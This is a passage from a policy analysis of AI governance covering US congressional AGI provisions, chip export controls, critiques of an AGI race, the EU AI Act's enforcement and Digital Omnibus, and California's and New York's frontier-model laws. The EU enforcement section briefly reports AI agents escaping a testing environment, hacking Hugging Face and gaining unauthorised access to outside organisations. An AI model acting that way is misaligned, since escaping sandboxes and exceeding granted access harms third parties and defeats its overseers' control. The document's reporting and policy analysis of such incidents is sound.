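These numbers are rough, and the survey itself describes its scores as noisy. Many quotations and some scores were checked by hand, but there was no second reader and no independently coded sample to measure errors against. The published list has mistakes in both directions. It includes Eric Burlison of Missouri for saying that AI will be among the century's most consequential technologies, which plenty of people believe without expecting AGI. It omits Torres, who had told the China committee that superintelligence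 would determine which country led the world. A member's silence is also weak evidence, since many members have views they have never had reason to publish. The broad finding that many more members talked about China than about AGI is the most likely to hold up under a better method. A proposal about AGI therefore had a better chance if its sponsor presented it as being about China.

### AGI in the defence acts

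The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy for the Pentagon, and Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call it one of the few "must-pass" bills, which makes it a good way to pass AI provisions that would struggle as separate bills. They count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, many of them meant to speed up AI adoption.

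President Trump signed that act on 18 December 2025. Section 1535 requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. A Senate bill had proposed calling it the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". According to the bill tracker Congress Docket, the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would co-chair it, and its members would include the vice chiefs of the armed services, several under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Congress dropped AGI from the name but kept it among the committee's subjects. Lawfare noted that Congress did not define the term.

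The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee has to forecast where AI is going, study what adversaries are doing, and write policy for adopting advanced systems and reducing their risks. It must examine technologies that could lead to AGI, including frontier models, AI agents and chips that imitate the brain (DefenseScoop, 2025). The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to create the committee, which must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

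Public sources do not clearly show whether the Pentagon met the April deadline. The report was not yet due in early December 2026. Even if it arrives on time, Congress will receive its first official forecast of AGI more than two years after the Commission's recommendation, and around the time Clark expected AGI to arrive.

A lack of staff could hinder this kind of work, because someone has to do the analysis between the four meetings a year that senior officers can attend. Congress's auditors found a shortage at a different body, the office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

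The next defence bill brought a much more ambitious proposal from Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican. Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who would have to:

- define tiers of AGI and run war games on the crises it might cause;
- write response plans that involve AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters;
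- report every year, in secret, on China's military AI;
- work out how to stop the most dangerous systems spreading, with possible lessons from the rules for nuclear secrets;
- assess the value of a centralised, highly secure project, led by the Department, to develop AGI.

The last item reduces the Commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project to a study. The reference to nuclear secrets could matter more. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen came up with it. A similar rule for AI would change how every frontier laboratory hires, publishes and sells.

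Harrigan also defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts "across a wide variety of domains", with examples including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, persuasion and self-improvement. This suits defence planners better than a definition that covers all intellectual work, because each of those abilities can be measured. "A wide variety" is still vague, but vagueness does less harm in an order to prepare than in a law that punishes companies.

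The House adopted the amendment without serious debate about AGI. The House Rules Committee listed it as number 153, with an official summary that mentions tracking Chinese AI capabilities and countering "adversarial AI" but not AGI. The House Republican Cloakroom's floor guide, *H.R. 8800*, shows number 153 in a package of 54 amendments that members passed together by voice vote. The package also covered LED lights on ships, anaesthesia for children's dentistry and the renewal of the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule. House rules allowed 40 minutes of debate for the whole package, or about 44 seconds per amendment.

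Securitisation needs an audience's consent, and most House members probably did not know they were being asked for it. This is a flaw in how the House works, but a fairly common one, and the amendment mostly orders studies and reports, which a later Congress can ignore. Approving a secret AGI project the same way would have been more troubling.

By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Congress had still not finished the bill in early December. In November, the Pentagon gave the office that would run Harrigan's initiative a new name, the Super Intelligence Office, but kept its mission and programmes the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

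Another member wanted the defence bill to address loss of control over AI. Sherman's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would add a one-sentence, non-binding statement that the government should work with AI companies on research to prevent AI from developing "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation" or its own goals.

### Chip export rules

The race with China has had its greatest legal effect on export controls. These controls exploit a physical bottleneck, since training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to export such chips. Congress exempted these rules from the usual duty to publish a draft and take comments, and from most review in the courts. Commerce can therefore introduce or reverse a rule within weeks.

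It first restricted advanced chips for China in October 2022 and tightened the rule a year later. The main steps since then, all by Commerce under the same Act, are these:

| Date | President | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden | "Diffusion rule": caps on chips for most countries, and licences to export the weights of the strongest closed models | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Trump | Licence required for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to satisfy the earlier China rules | Tighter |
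| May 2025 | Trump | Commerce abandons the diffusion rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Trump | Commerce agrees to license the H20 for China | Looser |
| January 2026 | Trump | Case-by-case licences for the H200, a much stronger chip | Looser |
| November 2026 | Trump | Licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

Biden's officials announced the diffusion rule a week before he left office. It put about twenty countries, including the United States, in a favoured group and limited how much computing power most others could import, so that chips would not reach China through third countries. It also used the 10^26 threshold from Biden's executive order to determine which model weights needed a licence. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not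 enforce it. Although the repeal removed a restriction, Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, praised it at the hearing six weeks later as a return to a "more strategic protective posture".

Torres explained to the committee why the H20, a supposedly weakened chip, worried people. It did fewer calculations per second than the best chips but had more memory bandwidth, which helps when a finished model answers questions. The administration blocked H20 sales to China in April and relented in July. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Lawyers pointed out that the 2018 Act forbids fees for export licences and that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. For the H200, the government planned to collect 25% as an import tariff while the chips passed through the United States.

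Selling chips to China for a share of revenue makes little sense if AGI will determine the balance of power and chips determine who can build it. The administration and Nvidia defended the sales by arguing that Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will buy from Huawei and build a rival industry, while those who can will stay dependent on American technology. Clark opposed this view, telling the committee that the competition "fundamentally runs on compute". Both sides wanted to beat China, but they disagreed about how soon the decisive moment would come. Dependence would benefit the United States over a decade, whereas denying chips matters most if the outcome is settled within two years.

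Enforcement has been weak throughout. Beall told the committee that smugglers had brought an estimated 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. The study he cited, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had a central estimate of 140,000 but a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Clark wanted Commerce to hire more technical staff to design the rules and check compliance.

Beall also described a legal gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy, over the internet from data centres abroad. He urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill left over from the previous Congress, and the House passed it in January 2026. Commerce then acted on its own with the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule as requiring a licence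 for the chips themselves when they serve Chinese customers in this way. "Interim final" means that the rule applies while Commerce is still inviting comments. It took effect seventeen months after Beall's testimony, which is slow for an agency with such broad powers. A future administration can withdraw it as easily as Trump's withdrew Biden's.

### Would racing work?

The best-known criticism of an AGI Manhattan Project came from people who also want the United States to stay ahead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if an American project came close to producing a weapon that could disarm China, China would steal the work, corrupt the training runs by cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.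 The United States would do the same to a Chinese project. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and recommend relying on it, while keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and building chips at home.

Sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence because a nuclear power can wait until it has clearly been attacked before it retaliates, while a saboteur has to act before a rival succeeds and must know that the rival is close. METR could not fully measure how much research was speeding up at Anthropic even with inside access, so a foreign intelligence service would probably do worse. A government relying on its estimates might attack too late, or attack a harmless project and start a war. Developers can also spread training across several sites and guard them better. These points weaken the idea that sabotage would keep the peace, but they don't make a crash programme any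 safer, since a frightened rival may act on bad information.

A second risk is that declaring a race can prompt a rival to start competing. Torres told the committee that the United States and Nazi Germany had raced for the atomic bomb, but the German army had given up on a bomb by 1942. American investigators found strong evidence of this in late 1944, yet the Manhattan Project continued. The Soviet Union, whose spies had followed the project closely, tested its own bomb in 1949. If China had no AGI crash programme in 2024, an American one would have given it a good reason to start one.

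Supporters of racing reply that restraint does not stop the other side either. Chinese laboratories were pursuing AGI before the Commission wrote about it, and American companies were already spending more than any plausible government programme. Clark also argued from values that AI from an authoritarian state would reflect its politics whatever its engineers wanted, and cited DeepSeek's adherence to Communist Party doctrine as evidence. That is a reason to prefer an American lead, though a lead in ordinary AI products, rather than AGI, would achieve most of the same benefit. Aschenbrenner's argument about safety is harder to dismiss, but it works only if the leader uses its margin to slow down. At the hearing even Clark, who wanted more testing, denied any trade-off between safety and speed.

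Analysts at CNAS have raised a more practical worry, that talk of AGI could draw attention and money away from putting existing AI to use. A general who expects a superintelligence in two years may see little point in fixing the data systems that today's models need. The Pentagon could do both, though, and during 2026 it was pushing commercial models into service quickly. The steering committee takes up a few days of its members' time a year, but a Department-led AGI project of the kind Harrigan wants assessed would need the same chips, electricity and engineers as the Pentagon's other uses of AI.

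## The EU's AI Act: rewritten during passage, postponed before application

While the US government relied mostly on executive orders and licensing rules, the European Union passed a statute. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the 27 member states sit, then had to agree on one text. They adopted the Act in 2024, but the Commission could not penalise developers of frontier models until August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law.

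Legislators added a chapter during those years because of ChatGPT. They later postponed the original proposal's central rules, six days before many of them were due to apply.

### The 2021 proposal

The Commission's proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It allowed "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants or estimating whether a suspect would reoffend, if the provider managed the risks, used suitable data and checked the system before selling it. Chatbot providers had to make sure users were told they were talking to a machine, and the proposal created no new duties for providers of most other software.

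The EU regulates lifts and toys this way, and the approach suited an industry in which a company typically built each system for one job. But a general-purpose model has many uses. GPT-4 can rank job applicants, for example, though OpenAI did not sell it as a recruitment tool. Under the proposal, most duties would have fallen on whichever company turned it into one, and that company could not inspect the training data or repair the model. Tekla Emborg notes in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the proposal did not define general-purpose AI.

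The Council had been discussing general-purpose AI systems since late 2021, and the position it adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, already covered them. But it left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk rules should apply to such systems.

### What ChatGPT changed

Parliament was still drafting its position when ChatGPT came out, so it could respond. The position it adopted on 14 June 2023 called for every developer of a "foundation model" (roughly what the final Act calls a general-purpose model) to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, to involve independent experts in testing, and to register the model in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. These duties would apply whatever the model was used for, a clear departure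 from the 2021 design.

Companies had already objected. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. Time reported in June that OpenAI had privately urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk.

The most effective resistance came from governments. That autumn, in closed meetings called trilogues, negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission were converging on strict rules for the most powerful models and lighter ones for the rest. In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected this plan and circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued that the risk lay in how people applied a model, not in the model itself. France and Germany also had companies to protect, Mistral AI in Paris and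 Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of Mistral's advisers.

Verfassungsblog also records the argument, made during these months, that slowing AI down would be impossible or strategically unwise. Emborg writes that industry promoted this view while lobbying to keep foundation models out of the Act. The view closely resembles the belief in inevitability that Leach found in the Senate hearings.

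After three days of talks, the negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 (European Sources Online). Developers of all general-purpose models would have light duties, and only developers of the strongest models would have binding safety duties. France accepted this, although President Macron complained within days that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also made a small investment in the company, and some MEPs concluded that the talk of European champions had mostly served American companies. The partnership weakened the claim that lighter rules would make Europe independent, though it doesn't prove that Mistral had argued in bad faith, since a small developer has to get computing power from somewhere.

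The EU reached a deal on the new chapter a year after ChatGPT's release, which is quick for EU law. The drawback of this speed was that the chapter's central threshold, 10^25 FLOP, appeared in neither the Commission's proposal nor Parliament's position. It first appeared in the trilogue, and MEPs later voted on it as part of a finished package.

### How the rules for general-purpose models work

The Act covers any model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, a definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*. This is a much lower bar than AGI, a term the Act does not use. The Commission's guidelines give more concrete criteria: more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

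Every provider of such a model must document it for authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must also test it, assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks.

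The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways for a model to enter the systemic-risk category. One is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also decide that a model is equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a company can contest the presumption, but only with evidence about what its model can do. The threshold therefore mostly determines who has to make the argument, which is the company for models above it and the Commission for models below it.

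The EU's threshold, unlike Biden's, was low enough to include existing models. By most estimates, GPT-4 was already above it when negotiators agreed on it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies were developing such models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, had counted more than 30 models above the threshold.

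Legislators expected the threshold to become outdated, and told the Commission to amend it when necessary by "delegated act", which changes details of a law without passing a new one. As of 27 July 2026 it was still 10^25. One reason to keep it there is that a model from 2024 did not become harmless when stronger ones appeared. That is reasonable, but it fits poorly with a definition that compares each model with the newest.

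### The Code of Practice

The Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

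The code of practice for general-purpose AI has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, each signatory writes its own framework, which defines levels of risk and states in advance what protection each level requires. The signatory then sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. Companies can update their frameworks much faster than legislators can amend a law, but this arrangement also lets companies decide where to set the risk levels.

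Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X, which offers the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went further than the Act. The Commission warned that companies that did not sign could expect closer scrutiny (Euronews, 2025).

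Signing the Code makes less difference than one would expect from the dispute over it. Meta, which did not sign, still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Signatories can cite the Code as evidence that they comply, but they get no legal presumption of compliance.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The detailed procedure for evaluations and fines came into force on 10 August,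 eight days after the powers did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Office is small for this work. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office prefers to start with technical discussions and to use its formal powers only when those fail.

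In July an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded companies that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

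Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and these agents were undergoing tests. The Act's preamble supports both sides. Under one sentence, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but the next sentence repeats the exemption for research. The Commission's case would be much easier if a model involved was already on the market, because the exemption would no longer apply to it.

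The dispute matters beyond these two companies because, in the scenarios that worry Kokotajlo and Christiano, a laboratory uses the dangerous system internally to do AI research, possibly for months before any customer sees it. A law based on product safety starts to apply only when the product is sold. The Commission is aware of the problem and on 9 October convened a special meeting of its experts on loss of control and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies.

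### The Digital Omnibus

The part of the Act that dated from 2021 fared worse. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and it came into force on 27 July. The new dates are in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

| Duty | Original date | New date |
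|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, education, policing and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for generators already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The delay will also exempt more systems for longer than the table suggests. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027, and every later copy of it, can therefore stay outside the rules as long as the design remains the same. Many products will lose this exemption fairly soon because software companies change them constantly, but the companies will have a reason to argue that each change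 was minor. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Other changes loosened some rules and tightened others. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, but they must take measures to help them understand it. Rules for AI in machinery moved to separate legislation. The AI Office gained control over more AI products, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Legislators also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026 and covers both tools made for this purpose and tools whose providers neglect reasonable safeguards.

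The official reason for the postponement was that technical standards were not ready. The Act requires, for instance, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the standards are supposed to turn such terms into testable requirements. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Many governments were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without the standards, companies would have had to guess what the law meant, and in some countries no authority would have been ready to tell them whether they complied.

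A second argument was competitiveness. The Commission presented the Omnibus as part of a programme to reduce burdens on business, and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had called for a pause in the high-risk rules in September 2025.

The third argument was the AI race, and it came from both inside and outside the EU. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned Europeans that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Three months later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a budget conference that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, rather than around 2050 as once thought. Scientists asked her to retract the claim after the Commission disclosed that it was based partly on statements by the heads of AI companies. Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible EU budget, not for delaying the Act. But if she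 was right, the delay her Commission was proposing would leave AI in hiring and policing without these rules until well after machines could reason about as well as people.

### Was the Act premature, or was speed a pretext?

The delay could mean that the EU legislated too early. On this reading, the Commission wrote detailed rules for a poorly understood technology, set dates for applying them before standards existed, and then had to postpone them. This would be an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is still new enough to control easily.

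The record fits this only in part. The rules that legislators improvised in 2023 for the fastest-moving technology took effect on schedule. The postponed rules were older ones for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, where harms like biased hiring were familiar long before ChatGPT. It was not too early to regulate these uses, but the dates were premature because Europe still lacked a set of technical documents and several functioning offices.

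The other reading is that companies used the speed of AI as a pretext to weaken the law. The sequence of events gives this some support. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both the high-risk and the general-purpose rules. The Commission publicly refused. In September its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, still opposed a delay, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, but two months later the Commission proposed one. The standards bodies had already missed their deadline in April, so the missing standards alone do not explain why the Commission changed its mind. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, has also found that people from companies and consultancies made up more than half of the main standards committee, so industry had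 some influence over the delay in standards that it then cited.

But the companies did not get what they asked for. The delay was less than two years and came with a new ban. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the Omnibus also left the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models unchanged. An EU worried about losing a race to AGI would have had most reason to loosen those powers. The missing standards probably justified some delay, and political pressure probably made the Commission willing to grant it. Neither the missing standards nor the pressure explains why the EU did not start with the parts that needed no standard, such as telling authorities which high-risk systems were in use.

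### What faster procedure costs Parliament

The original Act took 39 months from proposal to publication, while the Omnibus took eight. Postponing duties is easier than writing them, and as the deadline approached, each month of argument hurt companies that did not know which rules to prepare for. To save time, the Commission sent its proposal with a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment.

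Delegated acts could be quicker still. When the Commission changes the 10^25 threshold, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Those three to six months are roughly one or two doublings of METR's time horizon, and the Commission also needs time for drafting and consultation. If neither objects, the change becomes law without a vote in favour, so a future Commission could raise the threshold this way and free several companies from safety duties. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block a change, so an absent MEP in effect supports the Commission.

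Emborg accepts that this weakens democratic legitimacy but thinks the safeguards are sufficient, because either body can also revoke the power and because rules that keep up with technology serve the public better. This argument is persuasive for a number that experts can check, but much less so for the Code of Practice, which settles what the safety duties mean in practice and which Parliament cannot veto. In March 2025 several MEPs who had negotiated the Act complained that a draft of the Code narrowed the law by making it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The Omnibus then removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal act, a procedure that would have given national governments a say.

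Parliament had more influence over the Omnibus itself, because it went through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. MEPs insisted on fixed dates so that companies could plan, and they pushed for a ban on "nudifier" apps, which the Commission had not proposed. They could not have done either with a delegated act, which Parliament can block but not amend.

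## California, New York and the attempts to override state AI laws

American state legislatures can pass their own AI laws unless Congress overrides them, which lawyers call preemption. They have no vote on federal law, whereas the European Parliament could amend the Digital Omnibus. California's legislature passed a bill on frontier models in August 2024, three months after Schumer's working group sent its roadmap to the committees. The governor vetoed the bill and signed a weaker one a year later, and New York and Illinois have since followed. From May 2025, Republicans in Congress and then President Trump tried to block state AI laws, partly because they thought these would hold the country back in the AI race.

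### The bill Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote Senate Bill 1047 to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers, before training a model, to have defences against theft, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. They could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing critical harm or helping someone else to cause it. Developers would judge that risk themselves and needed no government approval, but the attorney general could sue them if they broke the rules.

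Much of the dispute was about whether such harm was realistic. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them science fiction. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, while Hinton and Bengio supported it. Critics also objected that it is hard to say what risk is unreasonable without accepted tests, which researchers were still developing. But courts apply similar standards of care to other dangerous products, and conclusive evidence of a mass-casualty risk might come only from a disaster.

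Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, 2026) because it covered only the largest models. Smaller, specialised models, he thought, might prove just as dangerous. Yet the law he signed a year later uses the same compute threshold and puts most of its duties on companies with large revenues. This suggests that the burden on industry was probably a bigger reason for the veto than the bill's narrow scope.

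### The expert report

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to help design a replacement. The group's three leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who headed the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute. The group published its final report in June 2025.

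The experts were unsure whether the most extreme warnings about AI would come true, but thought inaction would be very harmful if they did. They therefore recommended gathering evidence by having companies disclose how they managed risks and having outsiders check those disclosures, an approach they called "trust but verify". They also wanted reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and thresholds that officials could revise.

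Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July he added disclosure duties based on the experts' recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, 2025). An Assembly committee took more from the experts' report, according to an analysis by California Assembly staff. It required developers to disclose the capability levels at which they would take precautions and whether they could shut a model down, and it added a revenue test of $100 million to spare start-ups. The final version raised the revenue test to $500 million and dropped the shutdown disclosure. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

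Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The expert report made this easier, since he could sign a bill based on advice he had requested. It also gave legislators a ready-made proposal, and in Kingdon's account such proposals have an advantage when a policy window opens.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53 as enacted, using the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

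| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations of training compute, at a cost above $100 million; some fine-tuned versions | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning; no cost test |
| Companies covered | Developers of these models; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of these models, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
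| Release | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No restriction |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No duty |
| Public documents | Safety protocol and audit report, with redactions | Safety framework and a report on each new model, with redactions |
| Use inside the company | Same ban as for release, except for training and evaluation | Summary of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months |
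| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Maximum penalty | For violations that cause harm or threaten public safety, 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30%; also damages and court orders | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents |
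| Changes to the compute threshold | By a state agency | By the legislature, with yearly official advice |

SB 53's penalties are less ambitious than SB 1047's. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost at least $100 million in compute, so the maximum fine for a first serious violation would have been at least $10 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which most of its duties start to apply to a company.

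SB 53 also lets each company set its own safety requirements. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but sets no minimum level of safety for it. The company can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies could well do this, since KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points.

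Whistleblower protection also became narrower. An engineer outside the safety team who thinks a model is dangerous does not qualify for the new protections, though older California law still protects any employee who reports a violation of the law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrowing to late amendments.

SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of models they use only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and to send summaries to the state. EU officials are struggling to cover this kind of internal use.

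SB 53 will also be harder to keep up to date than SB 1047, which would have let an agency change the compute threshold by regulation. Under SB 53, the legislature has to pass an amendment. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the threshold will become outdated if legislators don't update it, and that the quarterly summaries could become a formality. The foundation is a libertarian institute that otherwise likes the law's narrowness.

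### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's final vote on SB 53. The act's first version resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to pay for an independent audit every year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

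Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators pass amendments she had negotiated with them. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Senate passed the amendments by 58 votes to 1, the Assembly agreed, and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026.

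New York's amendments to the RAISE Act removed the audit requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The state now requires the same frameworks and model reports as California and defines catastrophic risk the same way, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. But New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and its fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

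New York also created an office with the power to write rules, inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can therefore add detail without another statute, whereas California's emergency office mostly cannot. The drawback of Hochul's method is that legislators voted for a stronger law in public and then accepted a weaker one after private bargaining. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than eighteen months after the legislature first passed it, so New York has not yet enforced it.

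### SB 53 in its first year

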